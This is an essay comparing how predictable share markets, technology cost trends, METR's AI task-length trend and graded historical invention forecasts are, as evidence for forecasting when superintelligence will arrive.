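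Researchers disagree about whether this pattern is real. A century of data contains 91 overlapping ten-year periods, but only ten that don't overlap. With ten independent pairs of numbers, two unrelated series produce an R² above 40 percent one time in 20. Jacob Boudoukh, Matthew Richardson and Robert Whitelaw argued in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability* (2008) that when a predictor changes as slowly as valuations do, R² rises with the horizon even if returns are completely unpredictable. If they are right, the high ten-year R² adds almost nothing to the weak one-year evidence. Campbell and Thompson are more willing to believe the pattern, because a high R² over a long period would not make investors implausibly rich.

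Even if the relation is real, most of the uncertainty remains. A forecast with an R² of 17 percent has a typical error only 9 percent smaller than that of simply predicting the average.

### The size of price moves

Volatility is much easier to forecast than returns because turbulent days cluster. Trading doesn't remove this pattern. Someone who expects a large move but doesn't know its direction has no reason to buy or sell shares. She can buy options, which pay off if the price moves far enough, but if many people do this, options become more expensive and the turbulence still occurs.

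The standard model, which Tim Bollerslev published in 1986 as an extension of work by Robert Engle, forecasts tomorrow's variance (the square of volatility) from today's:

σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω + α*r*²ₜ + βσ²ₜ

Here *r* is today's unexpected return, σ² is the variance the model forecast for today, and ω, α and β are constants estimated from past data. With returns in percent, the values ω = 0.02, α = 0.08 and β = 0.90 imply an average volatility of 1 percent a day. If shares fall by 5 percent on a day when forecast volatility is at that average, the forecast for the next day rises to 1.7 percent. The extra variance then fades by 2 percent a day, so half of it remains after about 34 trading days. In 1998 Bollerslev and Torben Andersen found that a model of this kind explained nearly half of the variation in the daily volatility of the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, far more than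 any forecast of daily returns explains.

The finance chiefs could have used such a forecast for free. The VIX, an index that the Chicago options exchange publishes, measures the volatility that option prices imply for the S&P 500. The chiefs' ranges contained the outcome 51 percent of the time when the VIX was below its median, but only 23 percent of the time when it was above. The chiefs had therefore widened their ranges far too little when the VIX was high.

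Volatility forecasts work well once turbulence has begun but are poor at predicting its start. Boutros and colleagues report that in the survey from early 2008, before the worst of the financial crisis, all 280 finance chiefs gave ranges that missed the S&P 500's return over the following year. The index lost nearly half its value in that time.

### Seeing a bubble without knowing when it will end

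The economists John Campbell and Robert Shiller told the Federal Reserve in December 1996 that American shares were dangerously expensive. Two days later the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, asked in a speech how anyone would know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high. The S&P 500, then at about 744, kept rising for more than three years and reached 1,527 in March 2000. By October 2002 it had fallen by about half to 777, still slightly above its level on the day of the speech.

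Whether the warning was right depends on the starting date. Including dividends, the S&P 500 returned about 8.4 percent a year in the ten years from the end of 1996, but lost about 1 percent a year in the ten years from the end of 1999. Throughout the late 1990s, valuation ratios had predicted extraordinarily low returns, which, as Campbell and Thompson note, did not arrive until the early 2000s.

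Even someone certain there is a bubble would find it hard to predict when it will burst. Suppose it has a 2 percent chance of bursting in any month. The average wait is 50 months, with a standard deviation almost as long, and the bubble has a 45 percent chance of lasting at least as long as the rise in shares after Greenspan's speech. Investors who know this may still hold shares if prices rise fast enough in the meantime to compensate them for the risk. If they learned the date of the crash, they would sell before it and bring the crash forward.

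### What market forecasters have to work with

Monthly market forecasts are easy to check because a new outcome arrives every month. Campbell and Thompson could score them against nearly 80 years of returns, or more than 900 outcomes, and anyone who proposes a new variable today will have twelve more outcomes to test it on within a year. Long-horizon market forecasts are more like forecasts of superintelligence. Economists have only about ten separate decades of returns to test them on, and they still disagree about what those returns show.

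A market price is hard to beat as a forecast, so someone who beats it repeatedly has shown skill. A forecast that only extends a past technology trend takes no account of news, so a moderately well-informed person may beat it.

Finally, a trader who is often wrong loses money and has less to trade with, so her opinion has less effect on the price. Strategists don't stake money on their targets. According to Schwab Asset Management, a strategist loses clients if his forecast is too gloomy and credibility if it is too cheerful, so the safest target is close to everyone else's. Most people who publish dates for superintelligence are in the same position as strategists, except that strategists' targets can be checked every December.

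## Technology trends tested against their own past

Anyone with cost records can check a forecast of a technology's cost as easily as a strategist's target. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount and made hindcasts for each one. Each hindcast used only the six most recent yearly costs available at its starting date, and no engineering knowledge.

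### Extending the trend

The model is the random walk with drift, which is also the standard simple model of share prices. If *y* is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

where μ is the drift and *n*ₜ is the year's random shock. The forecaster takes the average yearly change over the past *m* years and extends it from the latest cost. If a product fell from $100 to $60 in five years, it should fall by the same proportion in each of the next two five-year periods, to about $22 after ten years.

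Many earlier studies drew a straight line through all the past costs, which assumes that costs return to the line after a shock, whereas in a random walk the effect of a shock is permanent. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

The model also predicts how large the errors should be. For a forecast *h* years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated yearly variance, is

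(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*h* + *h*²/*m*)

The second bracket combines future shocks with the error in the estimated drift, as in the earlier formula for a random walk. The fraction at the front is new and accounts for having to estimate the volatility from a short record too. With five yearly changes in the record, the typical error of a ten-year forecast is 7.7 times the estimated volatility. With 16 changes it is 4.3 times, and with only three the expected squared error is infinite.

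Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. Shocks in neighbouring years tend to be similar, so a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another, and the effects add up. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over into the next year. With a carry-over of 0.63, which they chose to fit the observed errors, the model matched the size of the errors at nearly every horizon. Estimates from the cost records averaged about 0.25, and with that value the model predicted errors that were still too small.

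The hindcasts give some evidence that trends last. Forecasts became more accurate as the record grew from four yearly changes to 16, as expected if the drift stays roughly constant. Actual progress was slightly slower than forecast over the longest horizons, although few records were long enough to test this.

Farmer and Lafond then forecast the future price of solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10 percent cheaper each year. The trend gave an inflation-adjusted price of about $0.15 in 2030, with a 5 percent chance that panels would cost at least as much as in 2013. A forecaster who treated each year's shock as independent of the previous year's would have put that chance at only about 1 percent, and so been badly overconfident that prices would fall.

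The use of solar power has been harder to extrapolate than its cost. Farmer and Lafond calculated that if solar energy kept growing by 42.5 percent a year, it would supply 20 percent of the world's energy by 2027. They offered this only as an illustration and warned that production strays from an exponential trend more often than cost does. In 2024 solar power supplied only about 7 percent of the world's electricity, and a smaller share of its total energy.

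### The technologies left out

The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped include crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. Most showed no clear trend, and nuclear electricity became more expensive. Farmer and Lafond used the whole record to decide which technologies were improving, but a forecaster at the start would not have had that record. If that forecaster had picked one of the 66 technologies at random, the chance of choosing one that did not clearly improve would have been about one in five.

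Leaving out unsuccessful technologies may not harm the error formula much, since a random walk can have zero or upward drift, but it makes technological progress look more dependable than it is. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeated their test on random halves of the data, but they drew every half from the same 53 successful technologies.

The original 66 were not a random sample either. Most came from published studies of falling costs, and researchers have little reason to study a product whose cost stayed the same. Many of the chemical records come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so they end before the oil shocks of the 1970s raised raw material prices.

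Forecasts of AI have a similar problem. In 2025, METR published its trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, after six years of rapid growth. People extrapolate that trend partly because it has been so steep, and some of the steepness may have been luck.

### Levels, directions and dates

The same model allows a direct comparison of technologies with shares. The yearly returns that Welch and Goyal studied imply a volatility of about 0.18 for American shares. Without dividends, the S&P 500 and its predecessor rose from about 17.7 at the end of 1927 to 5,882 at the end of 2024, a drift of 0.060 a year, or 0.078 if measured from the end of 1949. A drift of 0.065 lies between the two.

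To predict when a technology will reach a threshold, the earlier formula needs only the drift μ, the volatility σ and the distance *d* to the threshold in logarithms, such as ln 100 for a hundredfold change. The wait has mean *d*/μ and variance *d*σ²/μ³. The thresholds below are all about ten years away. The drifts and volatilities of the three technologies come from Farmer and Lafond, with falling costs counted as positive drift.

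| Series | Drift | Volatility | Typical error in level after ten years | Threshold | Average wait | Standard deviation of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor cost | 0.50 | 0.24 | Factor of 2.1 | Falls a hundredfold | 9.2 years | 1.5 years |
| DNA sequencing cost | 0.84 | 0.83 | Factor of 14 | Falls five-thousandfold | 10.1 years | 3.1 years |
| Solar panel price | 0.10 | 0.15 | Factor of 1.6 | Falls by two-thirds | 11.0 years | 5.0 years |
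| Share index | 0.065 | 0.18 | Factor of 1.8 | Doubles | 10.7 years | 9.0 years |

Transistor costs and the share index are about equally hard to predict in level, but it is easier to predict when transistor costs will reach a given level because their trend is steeper. A transistor cost forecast that is wrong by a factor of 2.1 is off by only a year and a half, while an index forecast that is wrong by a factor of 1.8 is off by almost nine years. The contrast is clearest for DNA sequencing, whose cost is far harder to predict than the level of the index, although the date of a given fall in that cost is easier to predict.

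The direction of change is even easier to predict. In this model, after ten years, transistors are almost certain to be cheaper, solar panels have a 98 percent chance of being cheaper, and the index has an 87 percent chance of being higher.

The wide range for the index is consistent with its history. The S&P 500 took little more than three years to double after Greenspan's speech in December 1996, but almost 20 years to double again from its peak in March 2000.

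Transistors are a favourable example. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies with steeper trends also tend to have larger shocks, with about 0.076 of extra volatility for each extra 0.10 of drift, so even a very steep trend doesn't make the date of reaching a threshold almost certain. By that relation, forecasts for even the fastest technologies would typically be off by about 2.4 years for a threshold ten years away, compared with 1.5 years for transistors.

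The table also treats the drift and volatility as known, although forecasters have to estimate both. For the index, 97 years of data still leave a standard error of 0.018 in the drift. If the true drift were lower by that amount, the average time to double would be almost 15 years. For transistors, 37 yearly changes leave a standard error of 0.039, but an error of that size would change the average wait by less than a year. DNA sequencing has only 12 changes, so its wait could easily be 8 or 14 years. None of these figures accounts for a lasting change in the drift, which has happened with some past technologies.

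### Experience curves and expert opinion

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. If production drives costs down, this relation, called an experience curve or Wright's law, should give better forecasts than a trend based on time, which doesn't itself lower costs.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 51 of the 53 technologies. Its hindcasts gave Wright's law a large advantage, because they used the actual amount of each product that companies went on to make. Even so, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than simple time trends.

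Production usually grows exponentially while prices fall exponentially. As long as both trends stay steady, the data can't show whether time or production drives the fall in price. For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues estimate that the price falls by about 23 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, and that the logarithm of cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year. Together these imply that the logarithm of the price falls by 0.121 a year, exactly the rate given by the time trend.

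The difference matters when production growth slows. If the growth of cumulative solar production dropped from 0.318 to 0.10 a year, Wright's law would predict that prices fall by only 0.038 a year, while the time trend would still predict 0.121. Lafond and colleagues did not establish that production causes costs to fall. Cheaper products also sell better, so falling costs may cause some of the growth in production. They also warn of a "strong sample bias", since their data come from much the same published examples.

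AI forecasts have the same problem because computing power, spending and time have all increased together. We can't tell from a smooth trend in test scores what would happen if investment stopped growing. Forecasters who extend the trend by date are also predicting that its causes will keep growing.

Experts can take such causes into account, but their record on costs is mixed. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, many forecasts for solar panels and batteries have been too pessimistic. Because experts have erred in both directions, always assuming faster progress would not correct their forecasts.

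In 2021 Jing Meng, Rupert Way, Elena Verdolini and Laura Diaz Anadon compared experts with statistical models on six energy technologies, using forecasts of 2019 costs made in various earlier years. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that the models did better. Their ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. But both methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies.

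Experts may be more useful when they rate a technology's characteristics than when they forecast its costs directly. The geothermal article describes a 2024 study in which Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much each unit had to be customised. They used the cost records of similar technologies to turn those ratings into forecasts. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the forecast ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. The method needs a group of similar technologies with known records, which is hard to find for superintelligence.

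### The trend in AI task length

METR's time horizon is the closest thing AI has to a long cost record. It is the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Length is measured by the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model runs, so a model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

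Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR measures it. Software engineers attempt each of 228 tasks, typically about four times, and the average time of the successful attempts becomes the length of the task. AI models then attempt the same tasks repeatedly. For each model, METR fits the curve

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes. A better model has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the two terms on the right cancel out.

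GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, as about 55 minutes on an older set of tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports the largest estimate as 17.4 hours, for a model from April 2026. METR considers its measurements reliable only up to 16 hours, and it no longer actively updates the series.

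The estimated speed of the trend depends on the starting year. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2019 at roughly seven months. Malo and colleagues report that the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, or a little over four months, with a 95 percent interval of 102 to 154 days. The slower rate multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year and the faster one by 7.1. In natural logarithms, the annual drifts are about 1.2 and 2.0, compared with 0.50 for transistors.

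In March 2025, METR reported that AI models' time horizon was doubling about every seven months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete half the time. Extending that trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have given a forecast of about 3.7 hours for April 2026, when METR's estimate was almost five times as long. The error after 14 months was about 1.6 in natural logarithms, twice the typical ten-year error for transistor costs. The trend would have reached METR's April 2026 estimate about 16 months late. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks and the latest estimate is outside the reliable range, but those problems are unlikely to explain an error of that size.

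### What the task lengths measure

To fit its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by allowing that amount to vary. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. An AI model therefore has to improve much less to go from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

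Nguyen and Fithian measured the models' ability directly, without converting it into human time, and got almost the same pattern as METR, so the growth isn't an illusion. The conversion is a more serious problem for tasks longer than about 30 hours, which the task set doesn't contain. If a month-long task is hardly more difficult for AI than a week-long one, a small improvement could move the horizon from a week to a month. If difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could stall while the models keep improving as fast as before.

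METR's tasks are also mostly about software, and they come with written instructions and an automatic scorer. The time a person needs for one of these tasks predicts well whether AI will succeed at it. But Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a weak relation for tasks that involve understanding video, and that another group found the same in 2026 for a broad range of economically useful work. AI may easily do a task that takes a person hours and fail at one that takes seconds. The software trend is therefore weak evidence about AI's progress on "nearly all tasks", which the definition of superintelligence requires.

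The required success rate also makes a large difference. Malo and colleagues report that the model with a horizon of 17.4 hours at 50 percent success has a horizon of only 3.1 hours at 80 percent. At the faster rate of growth, the 80 percent horizon would take almost 11 months to reach 17.4 hours. METR's curve would give this model a horizon of about three minutes at 99 percent success, though that is a long extrapolation from the two measured points.

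Longer time horizons have also had little visible effect on the software market so far. Malo and colleagues found that purchased packaged software rose from 46.3 to 49.6 percent of American software investment between 2022 and 2025, while the share of software that firms build for themselves fell slightly. Official statistics value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so they may miss some of the change. Still, someone who had forecast the time horizon perfectly in 2022 could not have predicted from it what firms would buy in 2025.

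### Other measures of AI progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, avoids some limits of METR's tasks by combining results from many tests. A statistical model estimates each test's difficulty and each AI model's ability. It links the tests through AI models that took several of them, so that models that took different tests can be compared. Epoch can add harder tests as the old ones become too easy, and the index already includes 12 AI models from September 2026 that METR's series lacks.

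Nguyen and Fithian note that the index is harder to interpret. Unlike an hour of human work, a point on it has no meaning outside the index. A forecaster can extend its trend to 2030 but can't say which score would amount to superintelligence.

Single tests are a poor basis for trend forecasts because scores on the leading ones often reach their ceiling within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues. Two yearly changes are too few even to use Farmer and Lafond's error formula. More frequent measurements would help estimate the volatility but do little to improve the estimate of the drift, which depends mainly on how many years the record covers.

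The cost of reaching a fixed score is closer to what Farmer and Lafond studied. Malo and colleagues looked at a programming test called Aider. The cheapest run that solved at least 60 percent of its tasks cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 in August 2025, a 39-fold fall in eight months. If that pace lasted for a year, the drift would be 5.5, eleven times that of transistors. Eight months is too short to establish a trend, and the falling cost of something AI can already do doesn't show when it will do something new.

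### The distance to the threshold

If the time horizon keeps growing from 16 hours in April 2026 at one of its two past rates, the time it takes to reach a threshold depends on how many doublings away the threshold is.

| Task length at 50 percent success | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every 129 days | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |
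| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 3.6 years | 6.0 years |

The dates range from mid-2027 to spring 2032. Raising the threshold from one work-month to ten work-years delays the date by 2.4 years at the faster rate and four years at the slower one. Switching from the faster rate to the slower one delays it by less than a year for the one-work-month threshold and 2.4 years for the ten-work-year threshold. The choice of threshold therefore matters more than the choice of rate, even though the two rates differ by a factor of 1.7.

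Random shocks probably also matter less than the threshold. If AI followed Farmer and Lafond's relation between drift and volatility, shocks would give the ten-work-year date a standard deviation of about 1.5 years at the faster rate and 1.9 at the slower one. This is a rough guess, since METR's trend is steeper than any in Farmer and Lafond's data. The calculation also leaves out AI research done by AI, which could make the trend accelerate.

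None of the three lengths defines superintelligence. A model that completes half of all ten-year software projects might still be poor at medicine or law, while one that falls short of that might already do most office work, since people usually divide it into much shorter tasks. Two people could agree about every point on METR's graph and still disagree by years about when superintelligence will arrive, because one expects it at a task length of one work-month and the other at ten work-years.

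Progress towards the longer thresholds will also become harder to measure. At four attempts per task, engineers would need about 670 hours to time one month-long task and almost 17 work-years to time a set of 50. A single ten-year task would take 40 work-years, and the results would not be available for a decade. The measure fails altogether for tasks that no person can complete, because there is no human completion time to record.

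## Graded forecasts of inventions since the 1960s

Someone has to judge whether a predicted invention exists yet, whereas a price prediction can be checked against cost records. Graders who have made these judgments for collections of old predictions report hit rates from 3 to 76 percent.

The best-known collection is in *The Year 2000* (1967), where Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight judges from industry and universities grade the list. Each judge independently marked every prediction on a scale from 1 (remarkable and came true) to 5 (ridiculous), where 2 meant a good prediction that had come true and 3 meant one that might still happen. Predictions with an average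 mark of 2 or lower counted as accurate.

Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45 percent of the forecasts passed. Predictions of cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes were among the highest graded. Predictions of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the lowest. Andy Hines, a futurist who had worked with Albright, was curious about the low pass rate, so he graded the list himself and got results that were "not much different".

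Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the predictions on their main list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser thinks they meant that this many would come true, though they may have meant something else. His reason is that they added a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range allows probabilities of up to 83 percent, so everything on the main list should have been more likely than that. If they gave each of the 100 innovations a 90 percent chance, they would have scored much better by giving each one 50 percent.

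### Whether and when

The Tauri Group, a consulting firm, later graded technology forecasts for the American Defense Department. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes two rounds, the first grading 310 forecasts and the second 1,055. For the second, analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents but could verify the outcomes of fewer than half.

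A forecast was a hit if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. If someone predicted in 1990 that an invention would appear in 2000, it had to appear between 1997 and 2003.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Experts forecast the most events that went on to happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, gave the most accurate dates. This difference is plausible, since an expert may know that a device is feasible without knowing how long funding, testing and regulatory approval will take.

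*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) gives reason to doubt the part about experts. Mullins and other analysts applied the same 30 percent margin to 435 forecasts of ten years or more, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Besides technology, the forecasts covered population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources. About 35 percent were hits, including 48 percent of those based on quantitative trends and 16 percent of those based on expert opinion. The experts were also worse at predicting whether events would happen at all. When the largest timing errors were left out, about a third of the events they predicted had happened, compared with two-thirds of those predicted from quantitative trends.

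But this comparison of methods largely reflects which documents the forecasts came from. All but one of the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study, and half of the quantitative trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural population. A growing city will probably reach a given size eventually, whereas a new kind of machine may never be built.

Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21 percent of the time. She assumed that events fall at random within a 59-year period, and the margin for a typical forecast covers about a fifth of that. She concluded that every method beat guessing, but she tested only whether any method did significantly worse. Trends, models and scenarios did beat guessing, with success rates of 31 to 49 percent once she had removed outliers, but expert opinion did not, at 17 percent.

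### Lenient and strict graders

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reported much better results. It collected 81 predictions of military technology for 2020 from sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel. Ten senior civilian scientists from the US Army graded the predictions, with partial credit for those that were partly right. A technology earned full credit if, by 2020, anyone in the world had built and qualified a working system, offered one for sale or used one in the field, even experimentally. The average mark was 0.76 out of 1.

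That standard is easier to meet than the Tauri Group's, because a prediction was not penalized if the technology arrived ten years early. Some of the predictions were also easy. One from 1996 was for a stealthy cruise missile, although the US Air Force had put one into service around 1990. Two others contradicted each other, with one source expecting an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another expecting none on any aircraft or ground vehicle. Kott and Perconti made the test harder in one respect, by rewriting "X is possible if research goes well" as "X will be available".

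The programmer Dan Luu was much stricter. He took futurists from a list on Wikipedia and graded their predictions as written. Many of the predictions were too vague or too distant to grade. He gave Michio Kaku an accuracy score of 3 percent, Ray Kurzweil 7 percent and Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Luu was the only grader, and Kaku's score covers only the part of one book that Luu had read.

The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had credited Kurzweil with 127 correct or nearly correct predictions out of 147, or 86 percent, citing a Wikipedia list. Luu's 7 percent comes from the same list, although the 147 predictions may not match it exactly. Much of the gap probably comes from how much credit each grader gave for being roughly right. Luu gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for his predictions as written, but would have given him 7 or 8 if judging only whether he got the general direction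 right.

Forecasters can also raise their hit rate by choosing easy questions. The economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has won all 23 of his settled bets. Luu points out that Caplan generally waits for others to make unrealistic claims and then bets against them. This strategy shows good judgment, but it would never produce an early prediction of a major invention.

### Why the hit rates cannot be ranked

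Muehlhauser later reviewed such exercises for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from them. One reason is vague wording. In 1964 forecasters predicted that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. Even a precise prediction can be hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but sources differ on how they define a city and may not give figures for that year.

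Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, which makes it impossible to judge their calibration. Many had little reason to be careful, since nobody planned to check their forecasts.

Muehlhauser's most serious objection is that nobody knows how difficult the predictions were. Few come with a naive forecast for comparison, such as a poll of educated people taken at the time, and he finds the random-guess baselines in both Tauri Group studies unconvincing.

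One small study does have a clear baseline. Kott and Perconti describe 18 scenarios for mental health care from 1981. Forecasters expected nine of them to happen within 30 years and the other nine not to, and they were right about 13. Coin tosses would do at least that well only about 5 percent of the time, so the forecasters probably had some skill, although a well-informed member of the public might have done as well.

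Graders who use the same rule can get very different hit rates. Kott and Perconti report that, under the 30 percent rule, only 14 percent of the technology forecasts of 11 years or more that Fye and colleagues studied were hits. The rate was 37 percent for the technology forecasts in Mullins's collection, which also all looked at least ten years ahead. Both studies graded old predictions, so the difference can't be due to forecasters improving between the studies. It must come mainly from which documents the analysts used and how they read them.

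The rule is also stricter for some subjects than for others. It allows a 20-year forecast to be off by six years. Transistor costs fell by a factor of 20 in six years, so a cost forecast could be wrong by that factor and still count as a hit. A population that grows by 1.75 percent a year changes by only 11 percent in six years, so a population forecast has to be much closer.

### A common baseline for inventions and shares

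In Mullins's study, 18 percent of economic forecasts were hits, about half the rate for technology. This is weak evidence that technology is easier to predict than markets. The economic forecasts were about quantities such as national output, which behave very differently from share prices, and most came from scenarios, one of the less successful methods.

A hit rate also differs from Welch and Goyal's scores for forecasts of share returns, which measure improvement on the historical average. Someone with no forecasting skill could have beaten even Kahn and Wiener's hit rate in computing by always predicting, after 1950, that American shares would be higher ten years later.

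The Brier score puts the two kinds of forecast on one scale. The last two columns assume that the forecaster gave every prediction in the table a 90 percent chance. They show how much lower the forecaster's score is than that of a naive forecast, so a negative number means the forecaster did worse.

| Predictions | Share that came true | Brier score | Improvement on always saying 50 percent | Improvement on always giving the base rate |
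|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, all 100 innovations | 45% | 0.45 | −80% | −82% |
| Kahn and Wiener, computers and communication | 80% | 0.17 | 32% | −6% |
| Shares higher after ten years | 90% | 0.09 | 64% | 0% |

The forecast about shares looks best when compared with a constant forecast of 50 percent, but it shows no skill when compared with the base rate. Kahn and Wiener's computing predictions look either skilful or slightly worse than the baseline, depending on which baseline is used.

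The base rate is a fair baseline for shares because investors could estimate it from a long record. Nobody in 1967 knew that 80 percent of the computing predictions would come true, so judging Kahn and Wiener against that rate is unfair. A fair test would compare their predictions with other informed people's answers about the same 100 innovations, but Muehlhauser notes that no such poll exists.

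### Were computing forecasts really better?

Comparisons within one study avoid some of these problems, because the same people grade all the predictions by the same rule. Predictions about computing have done well in such comparisons. When Albright divided the 100 innovations into nine fields, about 80 percent of the predictions in computers and communication were accurate, compared with less than about half in every other field. These rates are rough, because the fields averaged only 11 predictions each.

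Kott and Perconti found a similar gap. Predictions about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems had an average mark of 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Chance alone would produce such a gap less than 1 percent of the time if half-right predictions are counted as correct, or 3.5 percent of the time if they aren't. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate, but could not explain why from their data.

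Albright's explanation is that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, and continued to do so. This fits the evidence from cost records, where steep trends make dates easier to predict. But other technologies had also improved quickly by the 1960s, and forecasters could not see which would keep improving. The economist John Kay argues that anyone who projected earlier progress in materials, transport and medicines forward from 1966 would have expected far more than happened. In 1970 the futurist Alvin Toffler extrapolated the rising speed of travel, which had gone from 100 miles per hour in the 1880s to 800 by 1958. Passengers today fly at about the speed they did then.

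Luu also found computing forecasts that failed badly. Kurzweil expected the growth of computing power to accelerate, and Kaku expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020. Most of Kahn and Wiener's correct forecasts in this field depended on existing trends continuing, such as cheaper communication and more computers in offices. Superintelligence needs more than that, so the 80 percent hit rate is weak evidence that it can be predicted.

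### Early and late dates

Mullins, like Fye and colleagues, found that events were about as likely to happen before the predicted date as after it. If so, moving every date later would not improve the average forecast. The errors in Mullins's long-range collection were large, averaging 5.4 years for forecasts based on quantitative trends and ten years for those based on expert opinion.

The balance holds only for events that have happened, because an event without a date has no timing error. After Mullins removed outliers, 187 of her 423 forecasts had no event date. Some of these were about economic or population levels, but an invention that was predicted by 2000 and still didn't exist in 2018 was predicted too early. Including such cases would tilt the balance towards forecasts that were too early. In the post *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser had already given his informal impression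 that futurists are fairly good at judging what is feasible but often expect it too soon.

Kott and Perconti also did not count new technologies that nobody on their list had predicted, though they consider such misses as serious as false predictions. Failing to predict an invention at all is an extreme case of predicting it too late. Without a count of these misses, graded predictions can't show whether forecasters expect too much change or too little.

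Such a count would be hard to make. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post says futurists failed to predict home computers and the web. Another replies that Murray Leinster described networked home computers in a 1946 science fiction story. A third objects that writers published so many of these stories that one would fit almost any later invention.

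## AI forecasts that have come due

In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. That deadline passed in 1985, as have the deadlines of many similar predictions since. All of these predictions were wrong, so they are poor evidence of who forecasts well. More recent forecasters have given probabilities for smaller questions, such as the best score AI would reach on a mathematics test by a certain date, which are much easier to grade.

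### Early dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates took many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the middle of a range, the year given a 50 percent chance, or the median answer from a group of experts.

Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert. The two groups looked so similar that Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise had helped.

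That comparison was a mistake. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered, the database didn't record who was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", which seems to have meant an expert's judgment with no further argument. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were therefore in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field:

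| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

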